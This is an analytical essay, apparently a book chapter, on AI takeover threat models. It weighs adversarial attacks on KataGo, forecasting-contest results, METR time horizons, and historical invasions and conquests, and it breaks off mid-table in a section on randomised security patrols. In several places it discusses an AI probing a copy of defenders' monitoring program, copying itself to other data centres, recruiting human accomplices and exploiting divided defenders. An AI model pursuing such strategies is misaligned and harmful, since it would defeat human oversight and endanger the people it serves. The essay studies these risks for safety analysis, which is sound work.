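The more skilful side doesn't always win from an equal start, though Stockfish's record might suggest otherwise. Research on Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups, provides a counterexample. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public.

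KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It couldn't see KataGo's internal numbers, but it could query the copy for KataGo's move in any position, and it used this to forecast KataGo's replies when looking ahead. Because the adversary started from random play, Wang and colleagues first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

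The first adversary found a trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained an adversary against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

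The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo (without the passing rule) when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary.

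Humans could copy the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

This result is encouraging for defenders because it shows that a superhuman system can lose to someone far less capable who has found the right weakness. But this weakness was found by a long automated search with a copy of KataGo to practise on, not by human inventiveness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the weakness before.

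The adversary's search also depended heavily on predicting its opponent's moves. When it played two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, and it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games, respectively. Leela Zero shared KataGo's weakness, and Pelrine understood the trick well enough to beat it the same way, but the adversary had learned to use the trick mainly against KataGo.

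This therefore helps whichever side has a copy of its opponent. Developers can search copies of their own AI systems for weaknesses before an attack, though a system that keeps learning may come to differ from its copy. An AI could search the defenders' monitoring program in the same way if it obtained a copy. It couldn't rehearse against a minister or a general like this, so human unpredictability is an advantage here.

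### Repairs that didn't last

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, adding about half to the computing power already used to train it, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

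*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly. The first was the method KataGo's developers had already been using for over a year. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a slightly older version that examined fewer positions.

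Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against but lost 42% of its games against the next adversary. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. As a last repair, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but the new version lost 78% of its games to another variant of the ring attack.

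The repairs did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that it was easy to protect a program against any one known attack. But they couldn't protect it against an opponent who studied the repaired version and tried again, so whichever side adapted last usually had the advantage.

### What board games leave out

A chess engine can prepare for every reply because the rules define them all, usually a few dozen per move. There is no such list of the ways people might resist an AI. Defenders could pass an emergency law, cut an undersea cable, or do something nobody has thought of yet. An attacker can't check a plan against responses it hasn't imagined, so it lacks the guarantee that makes prediction unnecessary in chess. The best substitute is a plan that works against whole categories of response. The attacker can also change the rules, for instance by acquiring new hardware during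 the contest to replace what it has lost.

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, whereas both sides in a takeover attempt would have secrets, though hidden information doesn't necessarily favour people. Wang and colleagues point out that a different training method has produced programs that beat professional poker players. These programs look for a betting strategy that no opponent can exploit, which includes varying their bets at random, so they don't have to guess how a particular person will play. But poker players know they are in a game, while the defenders might not know that an attack had started, in which case they wouldn't be choosing replies.

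Board games also have only two players. Smerdon could decide to exchange queens and do it on the next move, while a group of governments might agree that a data centre was dangerous and then argue for weeks about who should shut it down. Some people might side with the AI for money or out of conviction. Having many defenders also helps, because fooling one doesn't fool the rest, and some would have powerful AI systems of their own. An attacker might also have trouble coordinating if it consisted of many AI systems with different goals.

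Finally, a successful takeover would allow no rematch. Smerdon blundered in the opening and lost his first game to Komodo, then won the next five as he learned what worked. Xiong had a losing record on his first day against Leela. If each of them had played only once, the engine would probably have won. KataGo's developers also could repair its weakness only after it had lost.

But the attacker would have the same problem. By December 2025 Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games against opponents online, and KataGo's adversary lost many games before it started to win. An AI could practise parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers or deceiving people, but it would have to carry out the whole plan for the first time against defenders who had never faced a takeover either.

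## The AI chief executive and the forecasting contests: how far better planning reaches

A chess engine gains a great deal by looking many moves ahead, because the rules limit what can happen next. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that this would help an AI nearly as much outside games. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead anyone plans, because the world is full of agents who are hard to predict. If they are right, even a superintelligence would have little advantage in the long-term planning they think a takeover requires.

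### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. A human chief executive runs one with the help of AI engineers and advisers, and an AI runs the other. In the first firm, an AI adviser that recommends a decision has to explain how the decision would improve something people can measure, such as market share. In the second, the AI follows a strategy that it can't explain briefly and whose benefits appear only at the end, so the board has to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman expect the second firm to have a slight advantage at most.

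The firms stand for the two sides of a takeover attempt, since people resisting a misaligned AI would have AI systems of their own. Barak and Edelman assume that those systems would have short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, writing software or winning a game of chess, where somebody can judge the result on its own merits. Raising a country's output over a generation is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently assess a strategy for it until someone has tried it. Barak and Edelman also count taking over the world as a long-term goal, since it might involve building up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and constructing secret laboratories.

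They accept that a powerful AI with long-term goals may exist one day. But they argue that people would lose control only if such AIs were also much more useful than any others in several key fields. Otherwise, people could keep up by using AIs with short-term goals.

One reader objected to how the essay sorts human jobs. Mathematicians, the reader noted, may pursue a research programme for decades before anyone knows whether it will work, while many chief executives worry mainly about the next quarter. The objection is fair, but it is more about the examples than the argument, which depends on how far ahead a task requires someone to see.

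### Where extra skill helps most

The essay includes a sketch of how prediction changes with the planning horizon. At first, predicting events further ahead is harder and takes more skill, data and computing power. Eventually events become unpredictable, as a chaotic system does. Beyond that point the best anyone can do is use a simple rule that takes little skill, such as assuming that next year will resemble an average year.

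Suppose a person's forecast starts with an error of 10 and an AI's starts with an error of 1. Both errors double every week until they reach 100, which is the error of the simple rule.

| Weeks ahead | Person's error | AI's error | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| 5 | 100 | 32 | 68 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The AI's advantage is largest at three to four weeks and zero at seven. Barak and Edelman quote a similar point from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. He advises forecasters to concentrate on moderately difficult questions, because effort makes little difference on very easy or hopeless ones.

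### What the Swedish scores measure

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use figures that Dal Bó and colleagues took from the Swedish army's entrance tests. The tests scored men's cognitive ability from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
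| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors and economists score higher on cognitive skill than politicians and chief executives, although they earn less. Barak and Edelman infer that cognitive skill matters less for decisions with a longer horizon. They argue that if it were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population in that skill. They find it implausible that companies are wrong not to hire cleverer chief executives, given how much companies pay for the job.

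The data support the claim only weakly. Chief executives of large firms have almost the same cognitive scores as lawyers and judges. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as having a longer horizon, so on their theory cognitive skill should matter less in larger firms. But larger firms have chief executives with higher scores on average, and pay them far more.

The doctors' high scores also have other explanations. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, while voters choose politicians for many other reasons. AI Impacts suggests that leaders may need qualities such as charisma, and that companies may accept a lower cognitive score to get them. An AI might not face the same trade-off. A better test would compare the results of higher-scoring and lower-scoring chief executives at similar firms. Even that would provide little evidence about an AI far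 outside the human range, because it would only compare people with each other.

### A small advantage is still an advantage

AI Impacts accepts that the advantage may be smaller than many people expect, but points out that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero. Extra intelligence brings smaller gains in a chaotic system, but somebody still has to find good rules of thumb and know when to apply them, which can be difficult. In the example above, the AI's forecast also stays useful for about three weeks after the person's has become no better than the simple rule.

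Small advantages can add up. Suppose the two firms compete over 101 equally important decisions, and the AI has a 55% chance of making the better choice each time. It then has about an 84% chance of making the better choice in most of them. With 1,001 decisions, the chance rises to over 99.9%. But if a single decision settles everything, its chance of winning is only 55%. A small advantage is therefore more useful to an attacker that can make many attempts and survive its mistakes.

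An attacker that repeatedly corrects its plan can also avoid the long forecasts that Barak and Edelman think are impossible. If a new observation every three weeks brought the errors in the example back to their starting size, the AI's error would never exceed 8, while a person's would reach 80. A ten-year plan could rely entirely on forecasts in the range where intelligence helps most.

Barak and Edelman could answer that people would also replan, with AI advisers whose short-range forecasts were just as good. The result would then depend on whether the defenders had equally capable AI and acted on its advice quickly enough.

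They are also sceptical about persuasion. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy knows that being more intelligent has diminishing returns. That is true of talking, but a parent can also offer the child a better toy or take the first one away.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Since 2022, forecasting contests have directly measured how well AI predicts events that depend on people. In one of them, the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on the forecasting website Metaculus. The forecaster Robert de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August 2026, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting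 company, has changed his mind, but he warns that Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. A bot can research every question and keep its forecasts up to date, which few people have time to do.

A separate Metaculus tournament makes a more careful comparison. According to Metaculus, bots answered 297 questions in spring 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, then combined the bot team's forecasts into one and did the same for the Pros, using the median probability for yes-or-no questions.

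The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots gave an event a 72% chance, the Pros gave it 80%, and it happened, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.9), or about −10.5. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a positive score means the bots did better. Because the score is logarithmic, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A team that gave only a 1% chance to something that happened would score 230 points worse than a team that gave it 10%.

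*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for every round in which they faced the Pros. The last column below converts each score back into a ratio of probabilities. The ratios are approximate because questions with numerical answers need a slightly different formula.

| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
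| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer result was a statistical tie, but either team might be somewhat better, because Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Four individual Pros still beat every bot in summer, down from nine of the ten in spring.

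Other comparisons are similarly close. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It hadn't found AI to be as good in its work for clients, though it described its sample as small.

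### A ceiling or a crossing point

If AI forecasters stop improving at about the level of the best people, that would support Barak and Edelman, because it would suggest that the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If AI forecasters keep improving and move well ahead of the Pros, that would count against Barak and Edelman. The results so far fit either possibility. The bots gained only about one point between spring and summer 2026, too little to distinguish from chance, and two rounds near zero are not enough to show a plateau.

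Questions that have a market price provide some evidence of a ceiling on forecasting. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as roughly 30% likely. ForecastBench gives forecasters this price when they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested could be shown to beat the price. The two that came closest were a bot and the median of the superforecasters. The price may already have reflected everything that could be known, or forecasters may not yet have been clever enough to find the rest. If a more capable AI consistently beat the price, that would show there was more to know.

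All the Metaculus questions are short-term, as Good Judgment points out, and the spring ones concerned events that resolved by May. Barak and Edelman expect skill to matter at short range, so they could accept a clear win for the bots on these questions. Comparing the bots' lead at short and long range would be more revealing. If bots beat people by a wide margin on questions about next month but only matched them on questions about the next five years, the essay's curve would look right.

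The human forecasters in these contests may have AI help. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros do too, the contest resembles the one between the two firms, and the human team with AI tools is still roughly level.

Even if an AI attacker's forecasts were only as accurate as its human opponents', it would still have the advantage of speed. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. To answer questions in one Cup, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and tracked the Pope's travels through Vatican newsletters. An attacker with this ability could forecast the behaviour of thousands of officials and update every forecast daily. But no contest has tested how well AI can forecast a government's response to an unprecedented attack.

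### Tasks that take people a day

Planning also requires carrying out long pieces of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tries to measure this ability. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%. AI usually finishes several times faster than a person, so the time horizon measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long it can work.

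The time horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. If the faster trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, after another 22 months.

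The speed of the trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

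AI does worse on ordinary work, where the instructions are less clear. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. That suggests a time horizon of about three hours for this work, far below 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated those estimates from a general index of AI ability, so the ratios are rough, but the gap is large.

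AI also has trouble with judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

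### Are they still tools?

This pattern is close to what Barak and Edelman predicted. They expected AI to be strongest where somebody can grade the result. A 27-hour time horizon doesn't refute them, because by their definition almost everything METR measures is a short-term goal, however many hours it takes.

One of their technical reasons has held up less well. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good results, had achieved very little outside games and similarly simple settings. They also thought it would struggle with long tasks, because the AI would rarely finish one and get a useful reward. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI completes 37% of tasks with 100 steps but only 0.004% of tasks with 1,000. Reinforcement learning has since produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It remains harder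 to use where success is vaguely defined or takes years to confirm, such as choosing a new direction for research.

The essay's distinction combines whether someone can check the result with how much planning the work requires. In 2022, work with checkable results usually needed little planning, but some of it now needs a lot. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent doing this has to choose its own intermediate goals and revise them as it goes. Someone can still check the finished program, but an agent that plans this way is no longer much like a calculator.

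Companies still leave the longest-range decisions to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. This division of work is like that in the first of Barak and Edelman's firms, although OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. A company might have people set priorities because it doesn't trust AI to do so, so the arrangement doesn't show that people are better at it.

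The essay is more reassuring about some kinds of takeover than others. A scheme that relied on years of political manoeuvring would need the kind of foresight that Barak and Edelman think nobody can have. But they expect AI to surpass people at hacking. Breaking into a computer and copying a program to another data centre are both short-term goals by their definition, because the attacker can see at once whether the attempt has worked. An AI could practise such tasks and improve at them without getting better at long-range strategy. Barak and Edelman answer that people could use short-term AI to secure important systems first, for example by proving mathematically that the software meets its specification. This would make the systems harder to break into even if the attacker could predict everything the defenders did.

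## The invasion of Ukraine and the Spanish conquests: plans against people who resist

Wars are a closer comparison to a takeover attempt than forecasting questions are, because many people in a war are trying to make the enemy's plan fail. Most people that a forecasting question is about don't know that anyone is forecasting what they will do. The two sides of the debate cite different wars as evidence.

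### Friction

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus argues that takeover stories overrate intelligence. The AI in these stories has no body, so it has to persuade, bribe or blackmail people to act for it. In one story, a language model wins the cooperation of China and Iran, wrecks American society within weeks, and then manipulates the Chinese government too. Elkus complains that things go wrong only for the humans.

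He calls what is missing "friction", the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the faulty information, breakdowns and resistance that accumulate and spoil plans in war. The enemy causes a lot of it, but so do the people a commander relies on, who may misunderstand an order, ignore it or lie about the results.

Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Putin planned it largely in secret, with a few loyal men. He needed agents in Ukraine to supply intelligence, provide collaborators and stir up unrest to weaken the government. The plan therefore depended on forecasts of how Ukrainians would behave from people who wanted to please their superiors. Informants misled spies, spies misled senior officers, and the officers told Putin what he wanted to hear. Elkus also blames poor military planning and bad luck.

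Later research supports much of this account. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) examined the covert side of the invasion for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023), the report found that the Russian services regularly exaggerated their successes and hid their weaknesses. The services had told their superiors that a network of agents would help the invaders. The BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* quotes the report's finding that Russia had in fact recruited many agents and that much of their support apparatus still worked after the invasion. So an attacker can succeed in recruiting people and still be wrong about what they will do.

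Secrecy also hindered the invasion. According to The Insider's summary of another RUSI report, Russia planned to invade in ten days and finish annexing territory by August, but the deception this required left Russian units unprepared to carry out the plan. An AI that hid a plan from its human helpers would leave them unprepared too. It could avoid part of this problem by using copies of itself, which can know the whole plan, though each extra copy gives the defenders another chance to discover the plan.

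According to Re: Russia, a website that analyses Russian politics, the plan was also modelled on the seizure of Crimea, with Russian forces quickly taking command posts and then putting the Kremlin's agents into important jobs. But Ukrainians had had eight years to learn from Crimea, so the same method was less likely to work again, as Trivedi and colleagues' self-undermining effect predicts.

### Drivers, masks and a concession

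Elkus also gives examples from peacetime. Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Much of the traffic on the internet is fake, because people get paid for clicks and views. An AI that tried to learn about people from online data would therefore rely partly on fabrications, some made by other AI systems. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities failed to get the American public to wear masks consistently. Elkus thinks the authorities had information-processing power comparable to a superintelligence's and a much easier task than taking over the world.

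These examples are weaker evidence than the invasion. The drivers could try their trick every day and see at once whether fares rose, while defenders might get few chances to learn how an attacking AI behaves. The drivers also took some money from the companies but not control of them. A mask campaign fails if a large minority ignores it, but an attacker may need only a few accomplices. An AI that asked a thousand engineers for access to a data centre and got 990 refusals would have ten accomplices, if none of the 990 reported it.

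Elkus writes that none of his objections "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios. He concludes that the scenarios are bad fiction, because human selfishness and unreasonableness always help the machine and never get in its way. This is a fair criticism of the stories, but a real attacker could expect friction and plan for it, as competent generals do.

### Three small expeditions

The best-known counterexamples are conquests. An AI would probably start in one laboratory with little money and no army. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that it would not necessarily need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over, since small forces have conquered huge societies without such an advantage.

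Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He was acting illegally, and when the Spanish authorities sent a force twice as large to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. He retreated to Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered. In May 1521 he began the final, successful assault on the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.

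Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. He promised to come in peace, ambushed the emperor's retinue and took the emperor hostage. After killing him, the Spanish ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The Spanish finished the conquest in 1572.

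Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, helped draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, and he did not benefit from plague or civil war.

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the invaders also had more "strategic and diplomatic cunning" because they had more experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had already conquered other places, while the people they attacked had never dealt with anything similar. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a gradual process in which each victory brings new allies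 for the next battle.

Cortés succeeded despite predicting people badly. According to HistoryNet, a history website, he drew the wrong lessons from his first battles. He didn't realise that most of the Maya army he had beaten were conscripts, or that the Aztecs had avoided fighting him only because their ruler had ordered it. He also overestimated his first allies, the Totonacs. He attacked a small party of Tlaxcalans, who killed two of his horses, but the Tlaxcalans later became his most important allies.

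This is strong evidence against premise 2, that a plan needs good predictions to survive resistance. But Cortés did need some knowledge. His interpreters told him that many cities hated paying tribute to the Aztecs, and that was enough for him to know where to look for allies.

### What historians dispute

Historians object first to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), calls it a "blatant falsehood". By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent histories and considers it misleading even to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated an empire. One of the eight treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among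 Mesoamerican peoples, some of whom found the Spaniards useful.

This correction changes the comparison with AI, though it doesn't refute Kokotajlo, who already gives allies much of the credit. The Tlaxcalans thought they were using Cortés. Carballo explains that empires in the region usually collected taxes from their subjects without running their affairs, so allies of the Spanish didn't expect the direct rule that followed. A government that accepted an AI's help against a rival might make the same mistake. Kokotajlo imagines a similar outcome, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up in charge.

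The importance of allies also weakens premise 3, that people are too varied for an attacker to predict. If people respond in different ways, some of them may join the attacker. Cortés couldn't have known which cities would support him, but he benefited because they didn't all respond alike.

Historians disagree much more about technology. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), argues that it made a Spanish victory inevitable, by Cortés or by a later expedition, even though the Spaniards came close to disaster more than once. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but their arrows rarely pierced metal armour. Cortés did not mourn a death in his own company until several weeks into the final campaign. Townsend thinks this advantage also kept Cortés's allies loyal, because they saw that they couldn't protect their own towns from the Spanish. J. C.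 Sharman takes nearly the opposite view in *Myths of military revolution*, which considers military innovations insignificant before the Industrial Revolution and attributes European expansion to local allies and the Europeans' deference to powerful states.

The evidence for Cortés's cunning is also weaker than it looks. In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés seized the emperor, Moctezuma, soon after arriving and ruled the city through him. The story comes from Cortés's letters to the king of Spain, who could lawfully annex a territory only if it submitted voluntarily or lost a just war, so Cortés had a reason to write that Moctezuma had submitted at once. Townsend thinks the arrest probably took place in April 1520, when Cortés was desperate because the force sent to arrest him had landed. If so, Cortés spent most of his first months in the city as a guest.

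The role of disease is harder to assess. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final assault, but it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. After readers stressed the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. His reading included the work of William Prescott, a nineteenth-century historian whom Dyck's review criticises for focusing on heroic Spaniards.

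Albuquerque's record is more mixed than Kokotajlo suggests. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (De Jesus, 2021) lists the capture of Goa in 1510, Melaka in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, but also a failed attack on Aden in 1513, the year Kokotajlo says Albuquerque completed the plan. The Portuguese had much better ships than most of their opponents, but their advantage on land was small and didn't last. A Chinese fleet badly defeated them in 1522. By 1546 the Sultanate of Gujarat could besiege a Portuguese fortress so effectively that its captain compared the attackers to the French.

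De Jesus also shows how unreliable the numbers in such stories can be. Some Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about a hundred of their soldiers defended Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus puts the attackers at 5,000 at most, and the defenders at about 130 Portuguese supported by Cochin's own small army. By that estimate, the attackers outnumbered the Portuguese by less than 40 to 1, not 800 to 1, even before counting the local troops.

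### The cases side by side

| Attacker | What the attacker failed to foresee | Recovery | Defenders | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2022 | How hard Ukrainians would fight, and how little the agents would help | The quick seizure failed, and Russia fell back on a long war | Mostly united | Small |
| Cortés, 1519–21 | How well the Tlaxcalans fought, and the uprising in the capital | Retreated to Tlaxcala and returned with a much larger army | Divided, with many cities on his side | Large, though historians disagree about its importance |
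| Pizarro, from 1532 | Manco Inca's rebellion | Kept the capital while support for the rebels dwindled | Divided by civil war | Large |
| Albuquerque, 1506–15 | The loss of a fort near Goa while he was away | Retook the fort, but failed at Aden | Divided among rival states | Large at sea, small on land |

All four attackers misjudged the people they attacked, so their mistakes can't explain why some succeeded and others didn't. The successful ones had somewhere to recover and found allies among the defenders' neighbours or subjects. They also had better weapons, at least in some settings. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages. Albuquerque's victories on land suggest that an attacker doesn't always need a large technical advantage.

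The retreat to Tlaxcala shows why the defenders' unity mattered. The Spaniards in Tenochtitlan relied on the city for food, much as an AI would rely on people for electricity and computer hardware. When the inhabitants stopped feeding them, the Spaniards' horses began eating the straw mats on the floors. Hunger and attacks drove the Spaniards out, but Tlaxcala then gave them food and shelter. A shutdown order for a dangerous AI could fail in the same way if one country or company kept the system running.

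The expulsion was also a warning shot. The Aztecs now knew how dangerous the Spaniards were and had most of a year to prepare, but they couldn't breed horses, make steel or build ocean-going ships in that time. The states around the Indian Ocean had decades, during which they copied Portuguese guns or bought them from smugglers. In 1546 a Portuguese official counted more than 130 smuggled cannons in the kingdoms around Cochin. A warning shot from an AI would likewise help most if the defenders had enough time to act on it.

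### Why the cases can't give a success rate

Examples of both success and failure are compatible with almost any rate of success. If 1,000 small forces attacked much larger societies and only 1% succeeded, the ten conquests would be more than enough for an essay like Kokotajlo's. If 90% succeeded, there would still be 100 failures for an essay like Elkus's.

Kokotajlo denies choosing his cases unfairly. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar stories from the same period, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. This is some evidence that the conquests weren't isolated strokes of luck. But he was looking for successes, and the three cases aren't independent, since he thinks Pizarro learned from Cortés.

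The failures are hard to count. Asked about them after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved. Counting all of them as failed conquests gives three successes in 9 to 15 attempts, or 20% to 33%. Leaving them out because they never found an empire to attack gives three out of three. Other cases fit neither category. Dyck recounts that Pedro de Alvarado led an expedition from Guatemala in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire, and that many of his people died crossing the Andes. He then discovered that another Spaniard had got there first, so his expedition failed even though the Incas still lost.

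Attackers also choose their targets. If Sharman is right that Europeans deferred to powerful states, they avoided many of the wars they would have lost, which makes their record look better than if they had attacked at random. An AI could also wait for a good opportunity, so its chance of success would depend partly on its patience, which a count of sixteenth-century expeditions can't measure.

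## Randomised airport patrols: what deliberate unpredictability gives a defender

An attacker who can choose among targets will look for the most weakly defended one. Security games, a branch of game theory, show how far deliberate randomisation can limit the damage, and their mathematics is more exact than that behind any other form of human unpredictability in this debate. In these games, a defender with fewer guards than targets commits to a set of odds for where the guards will be, and the attacker learns those odds before picking a target.

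### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two buildings, worth 3 and 1 to a thief. The thief gets a building's full value if the guard is at the other one, and nothing otherwise. If the guard always stands at the more valuable building, the thief robs the other one and gains 1.

Now let p be the chance that the guard is at the richer building on any night. The thief's average gain is:

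- at the richer building: 3 × (1 − p)
- at the poorer building: 1 × p

The thief will choose whichever is larger. Raising p makes the richer building less attractive and the poorer one more so, which means the guard does best by making them equal:

3(1 − p) = p, so 3 = 4p, and p = 3/4

Both buildings are then worth 0.75 to the thief.

| Chance that the guard is at the richer building | Average gain from the richer building | Average gain from the poorer building | Thief's best result |
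|---|---|---|---|
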